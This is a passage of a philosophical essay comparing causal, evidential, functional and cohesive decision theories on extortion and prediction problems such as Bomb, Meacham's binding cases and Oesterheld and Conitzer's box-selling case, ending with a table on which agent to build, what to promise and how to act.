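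Schwarz objects to the word "depends" in the definition of a fair problem. A causal decision theorist will say that the victim's loss in Mechanical Blackmail depends partly on whether the program is already running, which she can't affect, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" covers the link between her policy and the extortioner's prediction, the problem is fair, but then the definition has FDT's view built into it. MacAskill likewise thinks the claim that FDT gets the most utility begs the question, because each theory gets the most expected utility by its own definition.

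Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, proposed a more exact standard. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. If he expects to prefer avocado sandwiches but then tastes both and prefers hummus, he should obviously choose hummus. But policies can respond to observations. Even by the original probabilities, "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "choose avocado".

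That reply succeeds, and it makes the meaning of the lifetime comparison clear. Bob's policy of refusing is better by $500 on average. We still need to explain why he should care about that average when he knows he is one of the five.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill thinks a decision theory must at least satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know for certain what each of your options will bring, you should take the best one. FDT violates it in his Bomb case. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will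 ever predict you again.

CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb.

The case has the same structure as extortion, with the $100 as the demand, burning as the harm, and a predictor who plants the bomb only for people she expects to pay. A policy of taking Right loses $100, while a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of one trillion-trillionth of the value you place on your life. Left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. In Bob's example, refusers receive threats one time in twenty, so the policy argument for Left is vastly stronger than the one for refusing Alice, yet hardly anyone would take Left.

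Bomb also lacks a motive that may affect how people judge extortion. Many people would hate to pay Alice because it rewards her for threatening Bob, whereas nobody profits from the $100 that taking Right costs. If refusing Alice seems more reasonable than taking Left, that may be because people dislike submitting to threats, and a causal decision theorist can count that dislike among Bob's values.

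Demski compares the person in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Losing doesn't show that the bet was foolish. But the gambler's stake is already gone, while Bob can still save $9,000 and the person in Bomb is still alive. The comparison works only if they have in effect already placed the bet, which the critics deny.

Another reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the predictor learned only what the agent does when Left is empty, so an updateless agent who sees a bomb can take Right like anyone else. The case is troubling only if the simulation saw a bomb too. Extortion is always like the troubling case, because Alice needs to know what Bob would do if she threatened him.

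In the troubling version, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. The reader argued that you should still take Right if you care only about yourself. If you are the simulation, nothing you do matters to you, and if you are real, taking Right saves your life. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can't give this answer because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and can't single out one person in them as "me". The reader considered this a difficulty for people who follow UDT, but not for artificial agents, which needn't be selfish in this way.

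### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Someone answered that even a selfish person would want, before opening his eyes, to bind himself to taking Left. The reader replied that he had not bound himself, so he could rationally take Right. Bob is in the same position if he would have signed a contract never to pay but had no chance to.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, asks whether a theory can be excused for its bad results if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. In one of his examples, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, she gains by accepting the piece in front of her, so she accepts them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. She would have done well if she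 could have bound herself to stop after the hundredth piece. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had concluded that her inability to bind herself was at fault, not decision theory.

A causal decision theorist could excuse Bob's payment in the same way, by pointing out that the theory works for victims who can sign a binding contract. Meacham rejects this excuse because those victims face a different problem, and a theory's success there doesn't make up for its failure in Bob's case. Knowing everything would also help Eve, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice because it works for the omniscient. The excuse would be a good one if every theory did badly for people who can't bind themselves, but some don't.

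To show this, Meacham constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A strategy s says what to do in every decision problem the agent could face, and its value is

Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w),

where w runs over possible worlds, iu(w) is the value the agent initially placed on a world, and ic(w : s) is how probable she initially thought it, supposing that she followed s. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes. If refusing looked better to Bob at the outset, he refuses with the timer running. He needs no contract, promise or earlier plan.

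Some people objected that Bob should act on what he believes now. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory is correct, and that a strategy can take account of everything Bob has learned. Meacham is less definite about which initial beliefs to use. The beliefs a person actually starts with seem arbitrary, so he prefers those she ought to have with no evidence. But his theory's advice then depends on what someone with no evidence should believe about extortioners, which is hard to determine.

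Cohesive decision theory can also recommend bad choices to people who don't trust themselves. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going. Suppose Bob could spend $500 on a contract that commits him never to pay, and expects to give in without it. The best strategy is to save the $500 and refuse anyway. If he follows that recommendation and then gives in, he loses $1,000. Meacham concludes that theories like his become more attractive once the excuse fails, but he doesn't conclude that his own must be right.

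Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, find another difficulty in a causal version of the idea, which tells an agent to follow the policy he would have wanted to commit to before his first decision. Their example concerns a different prediction problem, but the difficulty also applies to extortion. Suppose Alice studies Bob on Friday and threatens him on Saturday. If Bob's first decision was whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, he would have wanted to commit to refusing before Alice studied him, so he refuses on Saturday. If his first decision is Saturday's, it is too late for a commitment to influence her, so he pays. His response to the threat shouldn't depend on whether he faced an unrelated decision earlier.

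### Supposing that the procedure had answered differently

FDT doesn't depend on an earlier choice, but it can require the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, such as that her procedure returns "pay" when it returns "refuse". Schwarz raises several objections to this.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, but they then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT prescribed paying, Alice would both threaten Bob and leave him alone. FDT has to block such inferences, so its probabilities stop obeying the usual rules. The agent treats it as false that the procedure returns "refuse", while remaining certain of the elementary arithmetic that implies it does. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives a rule for maximising expected utility from more basic requirements on preferences. Schwarz doubts that they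 can, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

He also asks how much else changes when we suppose that FDT pays extortioners. If we can't hold fixed how it treats mortgage lenders, it might recommend paying an extortioner because of the benefits of paying a lender. He suggests that the agent instead suppose she is the kind of person who refuses in this situation. That could be true of somebody, so she doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible.

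Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) also imagine things that can't happen. To show how this can hurt them, they describe a man who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will be in. Death predicts perfectly, but the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which would give him an even chance of escaping. He values his life at $1,000,000. Following CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he acts as though he already had at least an even chance of survival and doesn't buy the coin.

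According to Schwarz, CDT doesn't require Bob to imagine impossible scenarios here. Bob considers paying by imagining that his decision procedure returns "pay", and refusing by imagining that it returns "refuse". This is a good answer when the extortioner has misjudged her victim, because it is then possible for her to threaten Bob and for him to refuse. CDT's scenarios contradict the description of the problem only when the predictor can't err, and in that case no refuser ever receives the letter.

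MacAskill also questions how to tell whether a prediction depends on the agent's procedure. A predictor might go by nationality, having noticed that Scots and the English tend to choose differently. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and recommend the same act as CDT. A victim whose kidnappers judged him only by his nationality should then pay. MacAskill adds that predictors range from crude to sophisticated with no sharp boundary, so at some point a tiny change in the extortioner's method would switch FDT's recommendation from paying to refusing. Demski replies that every theory has such tipping points, since a tiny change in probabilities can also reverse which of two acts is best.

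MacAskill also thinks there isn't always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if its makers use the sign to mean "positive", and a different one if they don't. Whether Alice's model of Bob runs his procedure could likewise depend on how one interprets the model.

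These objections weaken FDT's explanation of why Bob should refuse more than they weaken the case for refusing. To choose a policy, he needs only the probability of a threat if he is a payer, the probability if he is a refuser, and evidence that his policy accounts for the difference. Refusers might receive fewer threats merely because they live in poorer towns. If Alice studied his character before setting the timer, whether his policy affected her decision to threaten him is an ordinary question of cause and effect.

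### Losing money to anyone who can predict you

Oesterheld and Conitzer give another argument against CDT, using a case in which a causal agent loses money he could easily have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are right three times in four, so the box he buys has a one in four chance of containing $3. On average, he gets 75 cents for his dollar.

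A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would take neither box, the first, or the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

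The seller can also make the buyer's loss certain by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He accepts because he knows he will otherwise buy a box, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

Some causal decision theorists dismiss predictors as too rare to matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people have a reason to create such cases when they can profit from them. A seller who adjusts the amount of money in the boxes can profit by predicting buyers' choices only slightly better than chance. Most people are at least that predictable, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

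Alice profits from causal victims for the same reason, but the argument applies only partly to extortion. Unlike the buyer, Bob can't walk away without losing anything once the timer is running. The point about incentives gives him a reason to be someone Alice expects to refuse, but no further reason to refuse now, because she has already acted. If he does refuse, he is worse off, but Alice hasn't exploited him, because she loses $500.

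The argument also doesn't favour FDT over every rival. Under EDT, the buyer should walk away, although the victim of Mechanical Blackmail should pay.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask separately which agent to build, which promise to make, and which act to choose now. The table gives the answers for Bob, a victim whose extortioner usually recognises refusers but has misjudged him. It assumes that Bob or his designer can act before the extortioner forms a view of him.

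| Theory | Which agent to build | Whether to promise never to pay | What to do once the timer is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | One that refuses | Yes, if the promise binds and she learns of it | Pay |
| Evidential decision theory | One that refuses | Yes, on the same terms | Pay |
| Functional decision theory | One that refuses | Unnecessary, since he would refuse anyway | Refuse |
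| Cohesive decision theory | One that refuses | Unnecessary, for the same reason | Refuse |

Schwarz would build a causal agent with pride or concern for others instead of one that follows FDT, but his agent would refuse too. The agreement breaks down if the extortioner already has what she needs to make her prediction. In Retro Blackmail, a causal agent won't bind itself to refusing even when it has the chance.

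Followers of CDT would buy a commitment to refuse beforehand but pay once threatened, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent would not want to change its procedure. Although Oesterheld and Conitzer reject CDT, they don't consider this kind of inconsistency a strong objection to it. A commitment can affect a prediction only before the prediction is made, so a causal agent has a reason to change his mind afterwards. They object more strongly to the buyer who pays on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday, because nothing happens in between to justify the change. In extortion, however, Alice sets the timer between the two decisions.

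A non-binding promise to refuse doesn't settle whether refusing is rational once the threat is real. A causal reasoner keeps the promise only if keeping his word, like keeping his pride, is worth more to him than the $9,000 he would save by paying.

MacAskill would judge the disposition to refuse and the act of refusing separately, each by whether it has better expected effects than the alternatives. On this view, which he calls global causal decision theory, being a refuser can be the right disposition even though refusing is the wrong act. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly described a good procedure for making decisions, while CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right, so the theories aren't direct rivals.

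Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that the correct theory of rationality could be one a loving parent would hide from a daughter for her own good. MacAskill replies that the world she lives in determines which theory would serve her best. Demski wants the best procedure to follow the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts. People still disagree about how to classify these theories. The title of a July 2026 post that links to MacAskill's essay proposes reframing them as "commitment theory", a name that suits the question about promises better than the one about acts.

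Whether to build an agent that refuses and whether refusing is rational once the threat is real are separate questions, but a designer can't build an agent that deters threats by refusing and also pays when someone threatens it anyway. If she makes an exception for extortioners who wrongly expected the agent to pay, the exception will cover everyone who threatens it in the hope of payment, and an extortioner who reads the code will see that the agent pays.
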